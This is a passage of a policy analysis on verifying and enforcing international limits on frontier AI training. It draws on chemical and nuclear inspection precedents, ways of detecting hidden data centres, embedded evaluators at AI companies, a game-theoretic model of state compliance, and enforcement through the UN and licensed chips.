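The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused state up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them inside the perimeter of a suspicious site. A state could hardly dismantle a nerve-agent plant and remove every trace of it in that time, but an operator could stop a training run and delete its files in minutes.

Inspectors have some protection against removal of equipment because they can monitor vehicles leaving the site. This would work quite well for chips. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kg, so the servers for 25,000 chips weigh around 400 tonnes, and moving them would take a convoy of lorries and a lot of recabling. Challenge inspections are therefore better suited to finding a secret cluster than to proving what it computed.

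The convention also allows "managed access" to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment and log off computer systems. Inspectors at a chemical plant can usually still examine the reactors and pipes, but in a data centre the computers are the evidence. An AI agreement that copied the clause would let the host switch off the equipment inspectors needed to examine. Its drafters would need other ways to protect secrets, such as the isolated checking computers that the previous sections described, or the neutral data centres that the UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests rivals could build and guard together.

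Nuclear and chemical inspectors can also collect physical samples. In 2003, Iran let IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, after extensively renovating it. The samples still contained particles of highly enriched uranium. A deleted AI model leaves no such residue, and a chip's working memory clears when the power goes off. Unless the chips had saved a record, inspectors would have to look for indirect evidence such as electricity bills, purchase orders, backups and staff recollections.

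Inspectors also learn less from finding AI chips than from finding nuclear material. Undeclared plutonium is suspicious wherever they find it, but 25,000 AI chips may be in use for answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the better precedent here. It allows factories to make plastics with phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, but members must declare plants that produce more than 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors may visit those that produce more than 200. A scheme could treat data centres similarly, requiring declarations above one size and allowing inspections above a larger one. But a chemical inspector can test a sample for something the plant should not be making, while an AI inspector would still need the more difficult checks on code, data and operation counts.

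### Looking for a hidden data centre

Inspectors need somewhere to go, so a scheme would also have to search for undeclared sites. No single method covers every case.

| Method | What it could reveal | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Registered chips that have disappeared | Chips missing from the register; secret use of chips that stay in place |
| Site visits | Chips, cables, cooling and current activity | Delays at the gate; deleted files |
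| Power and heat | Sites using many megawatts | Private generators; many small sites; a factory next door |
| Satellite images | New buildings, power lines and cooling equipment | Existing or underground buildings |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites and the purpose of a project | Fear, loyalty or a small, closely watched staff |
| National intelligence | Purchases, communications and plans | Errors; reluctance to reveal a source |

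Electricity is the hardest thing to do without. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling. The cluster of 25,000 would need about 35 megawatts, roughly what 30,000 American homes use. Ansari reports that infrared images could expose undeclared data centres by their heat, and that inspectors could roughly estimate FLOP from energy use.

Neither measurement shows what a computer is being used for, because climate simulations, molecular models and financial calculations also keep large computers busy for long periods. Satellites can help detect construction, especially because a large site needs a new power line and cooling equipment. But they provide little information about which chips are inside, and a state could avoid new construction by converting an old factory that already has a heavy power supply.

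Smaller sites are much harder to find. A two-year run of 10²⁶ FLOP on about 3,900 H100s would need around 5.5 megawatts, as much as many ordinary factories use. The 16-chip clusters in MIRI's distributed-training scenario would need about 22 kilowatts each, too little to stand out from a row of shops. Ansari mentions that training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, consumed about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages only 150 kilowatts, though the run was large at the time.

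Meters work better at sites that the owner has declared. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests fitting existing machines with tamper-detecting power meters and monitors for the connections between chips. These could record energy use and communication patterns, but not the content of the computation. If the readings suggested that a cluster supposedly serving customers was carrying out one large training run, inspectors could follow up. Even basic measurements have a drawback for the host, because the location and capacity of its data centres may be strategically sensitive.

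Experts disagree widely about how feasible it is to build verification into the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility" between states. It therefore suggests starting with self-reports and records that are hard to falsify. Companies that rent out computing power could also check that a developer had notified the authorities before giving it access to a large cluster. This would help with private developers who rent, but not with a government that has its own data centre.

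The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that the number of people in a secret project is a poor guide to how long a determined state can hide it. Supporters of compute limits often argue, by contrast, that a large evasion would involve too many people to stay secret. The Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments did not understand its scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. Employees may know about violations that satellites cannot detect, but the treaty had no inspectors, so Soviet employees with doubts had no obvious place to report them.

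The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protection as one of four main routes to verification. Besides the rewards already mentioned, an approval scheme could offer whistleblowers asylum and a secure way to send evidence to a foreign inspector. These offers would probably work best in open countries, where employees can travel and leave their jobs.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

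AI companies have recently begun to admit outsiders. In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company would give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would check the company's compliance with its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei calls this the key step in making promises to slow AI development verifiable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026).

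Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive access. Some information about compute and training is too sensitive to publish, so the evaluators see it in confidence and publish their conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model architecture.

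Evaluators inside the company can notice things that a test of the finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model may cause harm while the company uses it internally, long before release. The danger may also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model. Apollo has a stake in this because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the argument is sound. It also applies to foreign approvers, who would otherwise see only a plan before the run and perhaps a test score after it.

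A wider commitment followed on 29 September, when President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have an outside auditor or evaluator check their internal controls. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" (NEPM, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single method of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

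CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later, by 31 January 2027.

In the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution describes independent auditing as "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until the companies settle and publish their commitments. The criticism is fair, although METR's freedom to publish gives it more independence than an auditor whose client can suppress the report. Amodei cites as a precedent the bank supervisor who works alongside a bank's employees, but a bank cannot ask its regulator to leave. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed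 legislation that would include embedded evaluators, which could make AI auditing more like bank supervision.

An approval scheme among states would need more than these evaluators provide. They may learn more about a developer's training than any foreign inspector is likely to, but they assess companies that have let them in and do not search for undeclared data centres. A rival government also has little reason to rely on an auditor chosen by an American company. Iran's exclusion of inspectors breaks a binding agreement, and the IAEA's board can formally find it in breach, whereas a company that dismissed its evaluators would mainly be breaking a public promise.

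## Whether parties would join and comply

Inspectors get into a country only if its government agrees to join the scheme. After joining, the government can keep weighing what it gains by complying against what it might gain by cheating. Aarne and Petrie describe this choice with a simple game-theoretic model.

### A model of two rival states

In Aarne and Petrie's model, two major states or blocs have an agreement, and each can either comply or defect by secretly breaking the rules. Once one state detects the other's defection, it abandons the rules too, and an unrestricted race begins. The model uses four quantities:

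- Mutual compliance is worth 1 to each state, because it preserves the rough balance of power and avoids the major risks.
- Winning the race is worth W.
- The race ends in catastrophe for both states with probability d. The catastrophe could be a war between great powers, a disastrous misuse of AI or a loss of control over it. It is worth 0.
- If there is no catastrophe, the first state to defect wins with probability p. Losing is also worth 0.

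A state that defects first can therefore expect W(1 − d)p. Compliance is stable if this is less than the value of complying:

W(1 − d)p < 1.

The value of p depends largely on how quickly the other state notices the defection. If it notices at once, the two states start the race almost level and p is close to 0.5. If the defector has a long head start, p could be much higher.

With W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, compliance is stable if p is below 0.74. The defector would need odds of about three to one in its favour to benefit from cheating. With W = 2 and the same d, the limit falls to 0.56, so even a small head start could make cheating worthwhile. The table gives the limit on p for other values.

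| Value of winning (W) | d = 0.05 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.3 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.93 | Always stable | Always stable |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.95 | Always stable |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

Where the limit is 0.5 or lower, even instant detection would not make compliance stable between equal rivals.

Aarne and Petrie also mistakenly write that compliance is stable for any p if d exceeds 1/W. Since p cannot exceed 1, the condition should be W(1 − d) < 1, so d must exceed 1 − 1/W. The two formulas agree only when W is 2. For W = 1.5, the risk of catastrophe has to exceed 33%, but the printed formula gives 67%. For W = 4, it has to exceed 75%, but the printed formula gives 25%, which makes a very unstable agreement look stable.

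The values of W and d are educated guesses. For d, Aarne and Petrie start from a 2023 survey in which the median estimate among 2,778 machine-learning researchers was a 5% or more chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise this to 10% because the survey estimate included the possibility that states would cooperate, and probably excluded lesser disasters such as a war over AI.

The choice of W = 1.5 is a compromise. A state content with its position would have a W close to 1, while one that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount would have a W between 2 and 10. The agreement looks stable only if governments have a W nearer the low end of that range. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports that President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins", which suggests a higher value.

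### Fear of being second

The stability condition assumes that each state expects the other to comply. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone does best by cooperating, but a hunter who expects the others to leave should go after the hare.

A small extension of the model shows how much trust the states would need. Suppose that W is 1.5, d is 0.1 and p is 0.65, and that two states defecting at the same time are equally likely to win. A state's expected payoff is then 0.88 if it defects first, 0.68 if both defect at once, and 0.47 if it complies while its rival defects. Complying is the better choice only if the state thinks the chance that its rival will defect is below about 38%.

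If faster detection lowers p to 0.55, that figure rises to 79%. Good inspection would therefore make states less afraid of being cheated and less tempted to cheat.

### Testing the assumptions

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that equating losing the race with a catastrophe is unrealistic, because most governments would rather lose to a human rival than have AI destroy them. If losing is worth 0.5, with W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, the limit on p drops from 0.74 to 0.61. With W = 2 it drops to 0.41, and even instant detection would not keep equal rivals from defecting.

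The correction can also favour compliance. If a government values winning at 2, losing at 0 and a catastrophe at −5, then with d = 0.1 the limit on p rises from 0.56 to 0.83. The result depends on whether governments see defeat as tolerable or catastrophe as unthinkable, and the model does not distinguish between these two attitudes.

The model also assumes that an agreement eliminates the risk of catastrophe. A compute threshold probably would not, because many dangerous uses of AI fall below it. If a 5% risk remained under the agreement, compliance would be worth 0.95, and the limit on p in the main example would fall from 0.74 to 0.70.

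Assuming equal players is another simplification. With Aarne and Petrie's example values, a leading state with an 80% chance of winning would do better to race, though they suggest joining might still be worthwhile. Racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, compared with 1 for joining. The leader would join only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%, or if the other state offered something extra. The lagging state can expect only 0.27 from a race, so it has good reason to make concessions.

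Both states could also think they are ahead. If each believes it has an 80% chance of winning, neither will join, although at least one must be wrong. A government that sees no risk of catastrophe is even harder to persuade. With d = 0 and W = 2, the limit on p is exactly 0.5, so any expected advantage makes racing attractive.

Real violations also vary in severity. A state might refuse one inspection, research ways around the chip controls or train a forbidden model in a secret data centre. In the model, all of these count as defection, and the agreement then collapses. Research into bypasses is especially hard to judge, because a state might do it as insurance against a rival's cheating and never use the results, but to the rival it would look the same as preparation for a race.

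Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could survive a small violation if the violator had gained little and accepted more intrusive inspections for a time. But the discovery of one secret data centre would make the other parties wonder how many more there were.

### Checking compliance or enforcing it

Aarne and Petrie use the model to compare two kinds of agreement. Under a verification-only agreement, chips report what they have done but do not block anything. A state that breaks the rules can expect the others to stop complying too. Under a chip-enforced agreement, the chips block forbidden work, and no state can change the chips' rules alone.

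Chip enforcement has the advantage that a new government, or an existing one in a crisis, cannot simply abandon the scheme. Unless it could bypass the controls, it would first need a supply of uncontrolled chips. Aarne and Petrie note that no state currently has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, and that governments could deliberately spread production across countries to keep it that way.

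A verification-only agreement could unravel much faster. Every member would still own large numbers of unrestricted chips and could switch them to forbidden work the day the agreement failed. The sudden race might be more dangerous than one that had never stopped. But that danger could also make the agreement more stable, because states would have more to fear from its collapse. In the main example, raising the risk of catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.25 would raise the limit on p from 0.74 to 0.89.

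Aarne and Petrie nevertheless judge that verification alone would probably be more stable, as long as it addressed the original risks when everyone complied. Their main reason is that verification does not restrict chips, so other states can respond as soon as they detect a violation, and p stays fairly close to 0.5. Under chip enforcement, a state that has secretly found a bypass can race while its rivals' chips remain locked, and the rivals may need a long time to develop their own bypass.

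The danger is greatest if the bypass is a software flaw that works on every chip. The cheating state could also refuse to sign any rule change that would free the others. Aarne and Petrie warn that even the possibility of such a one-sided failure could make chip enforcement unacceptable to major states.

The comparison changes if states are very eager to win. For example, p might be 0.6 under verification and 0.9 for a state with a secret bypass, with d = 0.1.

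| Situation | Value of defecting if W = 1.5 | Value of defecting if W = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verification only | 0.81 | 1.08 |
| Chip enforcement, with a secret bypass | 1.22 | 1.62 |
| Chip enforcement, no bypass | Not possible | Not possible |

If winning is worth 1.5, states comply under verification alone, so adding chip enforcement only creates the risk that a state secretly bypasses the chips. If winning is worth 2, the verification-only agreement fails, while chip enforcement could hold as long as nobody had a bypass. The choice between them depends on whether it is more likely that a state would be willing to break an agreement openly or able to bypass the chips secretly.

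Aarne and Petrie describe one case in which chip enforcement would be clearly more stable, where a state could gain a decisive advantage, or cause a catastrophe in the attempt, by breaking the rules so briefly that other states had no chance to respond. With nearly continuous verification, the state would have to do this within perhaps a few hours, which they did not find plausible in April 2025.

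AI development has since sped up. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that progress had become drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. A head start of a few hours still looks too short to give a defector a decisive advantage, but nobody can yet verify compliance within hours. If inspectors come once a month, a defector could have weeks before they notice. This weakens the case for verification but does little to strengthen the case for chip enforcement, since inspectors would also need time to discover a bypass.

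A mixed arrangement might avoid some of these problems. In Aarne and Petrie's version, the chips would block the training of the most dangerous kinds of model, and states would exchange verified test results for other powerful models. Operating licences could help when a government claims to have lost some chips. If the approvers could prove that nobody had renewed those chips' licences, other governments would have less reason to suspect a secret data centre.

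### Why states might want a veto

States that are behind in AI have the most to gain from a scheme. Aarne and Petrie expect that states would rarely use their vetoes. A veto would mainly give lagging states leverage to ask the leader to slow down or share its technology. They compare this leverage with an idea from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to deter any of them from seizing a dominant lead. Withholding a signature would be a much less dangerous threat than sabotage.

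The leader in AI might accept a multi-party veto scheme to avoid a war. A militarily powerful state that is falling behind in AI may feel pressure to use its strength before losing it. The leader could promise never to exploit its future advantage, but it might break that promise once it was strong enough. Rules that the leader cannot change alone would make the promise more credible.

States leading in AI would still prefer to give up less. Aarne and Petrie contrast two assurances such a state could offer. Under a balance-of-power guarantee, it limits or shares its AI capabilities, for instance by accepting a veto or giving rivals secure access to its best models. Under a sovereignty guarantee, it keeps advancing but promises not to build anything that would threaten other states, such as missile defences good enough to make their nuclear weapons useless.

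A sovereignty guarantee requires the leader to give up much less than a balance-of-power guarantee does, but it is harder to verify. By the time an unforeseen weapon appears, the lagging states might be too far behind to respond to a broken promise. They therefore have a reason to push for a balance-of-power guarantee early, while they still have economic and military leverage. The leader has an incentive to delay negotiations until its lead has grown.

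Smaller states have less to bargain with. A shared seat could give them some say in AI development, but a small state that disagreed with its bloc would have no veto of its own.

### Power over other countries' technology

The same leverage gives a leading state a strong reason to stay out, because a rival could use its veto to demand unrelated concessions. Sastry and colleagues warn about the power each veto holder would have, and they list concentration of power among the general risks of controlling compute. They also expect controls to give countries a reason to evade them or build separate supply chains, which would reduce the scheme's coverage.

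China and the United States already restrict each other's access to technology and materials. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, China responded to American tariffs in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, which many industries need. The United States restricts China's access to chips. In WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says that each country wants to prevent the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it. A chip that needs a foreign signature deliberately creates such a chokepoint, though each country would hold one over the other.

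A dispute in 2025 showed how sensitive governments and companies are about controls built into chips. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20 chip, citing calls in the United States for tracking features in exported chips. On 5 August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied that its chips had backdoors or "kill switches" and argued that they never should, because hackers would target a built-in off-switch.

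An approval scheme needs an off-switch much like the one that the Chinese regulator feared and Nvidia rejected. China objected to control by the United States alone, so it might see a chip differently if it held one of the keys. It would still have to be sure that the American designer had not added a second, secret off-switch. Reber's objection applies no matter who holds the keys, because a flaw in the switch could let an outsider turn off chips in every member country.

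To prevent abuse, Aarne and Petrie propose that states commit, in national laws or even constitutions, to using the system only against real threats to international security. The controls would apply to specialised AI chips, not to personal devices. Sastry and colleagues would also exempt small-scale computing, review the controls periodically, and use them only for risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs.

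These limits would protect individual users better than they would protect states. A rival would have reasons to block any training run big enough to need approval, and it could call almost any frontier model "a real threat to international security".

Verification-only agreements avoid most of this problem. Aarne and Petrie point out that the owner of a chip would always know what it was proving and could refuse an illegitimate request. The other states might retaliate, but they could not switch the chip off. A government that cares most about sovereignty would therefore have a reason to prefer verification, apart from the stability argument.

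### Inspection and military secrets

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but what they see may help an enemy attack it. If no level of access is both enough to verify compliance and safe for the inspected state, the states keep arming even though both would be better off with a deal. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War.

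The trade-off between verification and military secrecy could be severe for AI. The same data centre might train a commercial model and analyse military intelligence on the same day. An inspector who learned enough to rule out a secret training run might also learn how much computing power the armed forces use and where a missile or cyberattack would do the most damage.

Aarne and Petrie hope that chips able to prove a single fact without revealing anything else would ease the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. This is the best answer available, but a state would have to be confident that the device reporting on its military computers does nothing more. People would also still have to count chips and search for undeclared sites in person.

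### Amodei's proposal and Beijing's reply

In late 2026, whether rival states would restrain AI together became a matter of public dispute. On 12 September, Amodei proposed slowing the development of frontier AI. His plan calls first for embedded evaluators in each company and second for coordination among democracies. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, although Amodei says compliance would be difficult to verify.

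The Los Angeles Times describes four possible levels of international agreement in the proposal, from the most to the least feasible:

1. States ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
2. They test models for serious risks before release, perhaps through a global standards body.
3. They set a "speed limit" on AI systems that build improved versions of themselves.
4. They substantially limit the overall rate of AI development, or even pause it.

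Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. He argues that a state that slowed from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress would lose little strategic advantage and could become much safer. In terms of Aarne and Petrie's model, the two sides would give up less by complying, so mutual compliance would be worth more to them. But a state that secretly ignored the speed limit might still gain a large lead, and the limit would be harder to verify than a count of missiles.

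According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and he argues that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. A Chinese veto over American training would be hard to reconcile with that condition, and Amodei does not propose that foreign governments approve training runs.

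WYSO reports that on 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. In the same report, Lee asks what safety cooperation would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to frontier compute.

Chinese state media were harsher. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, complained that Amodei openly seeks to widen the American lead even though he accepts that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). China Daily objected that a global safety framework without China is "not quite global", but it also called for cooperation on risks that neither country could manage alone (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese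 state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*).

Export controls could increase the leading state's bargaining power, and it could offer to lift them as one benefit of joining. But the Chinese criticism points to a real difficulty if the controls continue after an agreement, because the lagging state would then be promising to limit its use of chips it cannot buy. Amodei's argument is also reasonable, because a country that gave up its lead before it could verify the other's compliance would have little protection if the agreement failed.

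Other critics worry about who would write the rules. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects in the Los Angeles Times that a few powerful companies in one country would agree on the standards and on how fast the technology should advance. Governments without a frontier developer could make the same complaint about a scheme that gave keys only to the major powers.

In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable. He repeated that the United States should seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Parekh (2026) notes in the newsletter post *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is delaying the main training of its next model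 by at least six weeks. Anthropic chose both delays itself, and no outside party has a veto.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump rejected calls for his government to slow AI development. On 14 September, he described them as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to WYSO. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before meeting President Xi in Washington later that month, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China took the same position.

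The Trump-Xi summit produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to the White House fact sheet in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Neither gives one government any control over the other's training. Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to CBS News, he said that the United States led China by a year or more and that a country in the lead does not open its technology to others.

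The Trump administration has also avoided mandatory approval at home. The voluntary White House accord of 29 September does not require government permission before training. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the accord calls for outside audits, internal controls, a team to check those controls and a board committee, and that these measures could later become law.

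By November, the American position had become somewhat more cooperative. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but that they should have no illusions about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Shared testing methods could eventually help approvers judge a training run, though the two governments have not publicly discussed approval.

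The chip dispute continued alongside these talks. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. This affects the renting of chips abroad, which earlier export controls had largely left unrestricted. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

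Three days after the new rules, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, where Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on safety and keep AI under human control. Bessent said on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions and that the United States will keep restricting chip sales to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

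These agreements impose little on either side. A government can report an incident or keep an officer in charge of a weapon without giving up its lead, and neither promise requires foreign inspectors. A veto over training would require the United States to accept limits that its president has rejected, and China to trust chips that its regulators have treated as a security risk.

In Aarne and Petrie's model, a serious accident could make both governments more willing to comply. If it convinced them that d was 0.3 instead of 0.1, then with W = 2 the limit on p would rise from 0.56 to 0.71. Faster detection would also help by lowering p. A narrower American lead would help too, because the United States would have less to gain from staying outside. However, a government that has just seen how powerful AI is might also raise its estimate of W. If W rose from 2 to 3, the limit would fall to 0.48,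 and the two states would be less willing to comply than before the accident.

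## Enforcement after a violation is found

In Aarne and Petrie's model, a state that detects cheating immediately abandons the rules too. Real governments first have to agree that a violation took place and then decide how to respond. In *After Detection* (1961), Fred Iklé argued that arms control debates concentrated on catching violators and neglected what would happen next. Roberts, in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, calls this the fundamental question of compliance and repeats Iklé's warning that "detecting violations is not enough".

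Iklé had set out the reasoning a year earlier in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a study for RAND. The risk of detection deters a government only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He examined four kinds of consequence: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go beyond restoration.

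Under an agreement on AI training, restoration would mean the other states training comparable models. If they discover a 116-day run on the day it ends and immediately start a similar one on similar chips, they will still be 116 days behind. Any further response, such as sanctions or an attack, has to offset the advantage the violator gained in the meantime.

A veto over the response makes cheating harder to deter. With W = 2, d = 0.1 and p = 0.65 in Aarne and Petrie's model, cheating is worth 1.17 and complying is worth 1, so the expected punishment must reduce the violator's payoff by more than 0.17. If the violator thinks it has an even chance of escaping punishment, the punishment must reduce its payoff by more than 0.34, about a third of what the agreement is worth to it. If it expects an ally to block nine punishments in ten, the reduction must be more than 1.7.

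### Who can block each step

Enforcement requires someone to find evidence, judge whether it shows a violation, decide on a response and carry it out. The table compares the Iranian nuclear case with two arrangements for AI: the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, and chips that need an operating licence signed by every approver.

| Step | Iran's nuclear programme | MIRI's draft agreement | Chips with unanimous licences |
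|---|---|---|---|
| Finding evidence | IAEA inspectors, if Iran lets them in | National intelligence, or inspections that the US and China both approve | Inspectors or national intelligence |
| Judging it | The IAEA's board, where nobody has a veto | The US and China by consensus | Each approver for itself |
| Deciding on a response | The UN Security Council | The US and China by consensus, or any member acting alone | Any approver, by not signing |
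| Carrying it out | Each state separately | Whichever states are willing | The chips, when their licences expire |

Decisions can be slow even without a veto. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in June 2025 but did not vote to refer it to the Security Council until 9 September 2026 (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

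### The Security Council

The Security Council can authorise force or impose sanctions that bind every UN member. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when the Council votes on sanctions or force. A permanent member can therefore veto enforcement against itself.

Permanent members also protect their partners. In May 2022, Russia and China vetoed new sanctions on North Korea over its missile tests, although the other 13 members voted in favour. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the existing sanctions. This ended 14 years of independent UN monitoring, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). The sanctions stayed in force, but the Council lost its main source of evidence about who was breaking them.

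The same rule would make the Council a weak enforcer of limits on AI training. The United States and China, where most of the world's AI compute is, are both permanent members. The Council might act against a smaller state that trained a forbidden model, but the United States and China, the two states best able to train one, could each veto any penalty.

### Snapback: turning the veto round

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal found a way around this problem. The deal suspended UN sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme, and Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions without Russian or Chinese votes. The negotiators therefore reversed the question the Council would have to decide.

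The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions* describes how any participant in the Iran nuclear deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to continue the sanctions relief. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution, and members that opposed the sanctions could not use a veto to stop their return.

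France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the mechanism on 28 August 2025, 51 days before it would have expired. On 19 September, a resolution to continue the relief received four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions. A Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the relief for six months failed by the same vote a week later, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. No state needed to use the reversed veto, because neither resolution came close to the required nine votes, but the procedure prevented Russia and China from vetoing the return of sanctions.

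Russia and China did not accept the result. They pointed out that the United States had left the deal in 2018, and Russia argued that the three European governments had lost the right to complain by violating the deal themselves. Both say the sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025, when the underlying resolution was due to expire.

In March 2026, they objected to the Council meeting to discuss the restored sanctions. They lost by 11 votes to 2, with two abstentions, and the meeting went ahead because vetoes do not apply to procedural questions. On 17 September, an American proposal to renew the panel of experts on the Iran sanctions received the same count, but it failed because the veto applied.

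The Council's sanctions committee for Iran cannot work because the members have not agreed on a chair. The National reports that Russia and China also rejected eight candidates for the expert panel in April.

It is therefore hard to establish how far states have applied the sanctions. The measures are meant to freeze Iranian assets abroad, stop arms deals with Iran and penalise work on its ballistic missiles, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The European Union restored its own matching measures within days. Russia and China deny that any UN sanctions are in force, and Britain accuses Russia of helping Iran evade them. Despite the sanctions, Iran has not readmitted inspectors to the bombed sites.

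Snapback made the decision to reimpose sanctions automatic, but carrying it out still required agreement. A committee needed a chair and the monitors needed a mandate, and opponents who could no longer block the sanctions could block either of these. A treaty on AI training could avoid part of this problem by appointing its monitors for a long term and keeping them in place unless a vote removes them.

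Licensed chips could also enforce the snapback rule automatically. For example, the approvers' servers could stop issuing licences to an accused state a week after a complaint unless a majority voted to continue. The state's allies could call this illegal, as Russia and China did, but its licensed chips would still stop working. A false complaint would stop them just as reliably, because the chips would respond the same way whether licences were withheld as punishment or as blackmail.

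### Leaving the agreement

A state that expects punishment may leave the agreement. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member may withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 and suspended it one day before it would have taken effect. When it announced its withdrawal again on 10 January 2003, it argued that only one day of notice remained.

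North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the Security Council then imposed sanctions. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for acting against a state that has already left a treaty, but concede that the consequences were not enough to stop North Korea's programme. Other states had almost four years between North Korea's announcement that it was withdrawing from the treaty and the test, whereas a state that left an AI agreement with its chips in working order could finish a frontier training run in four months.

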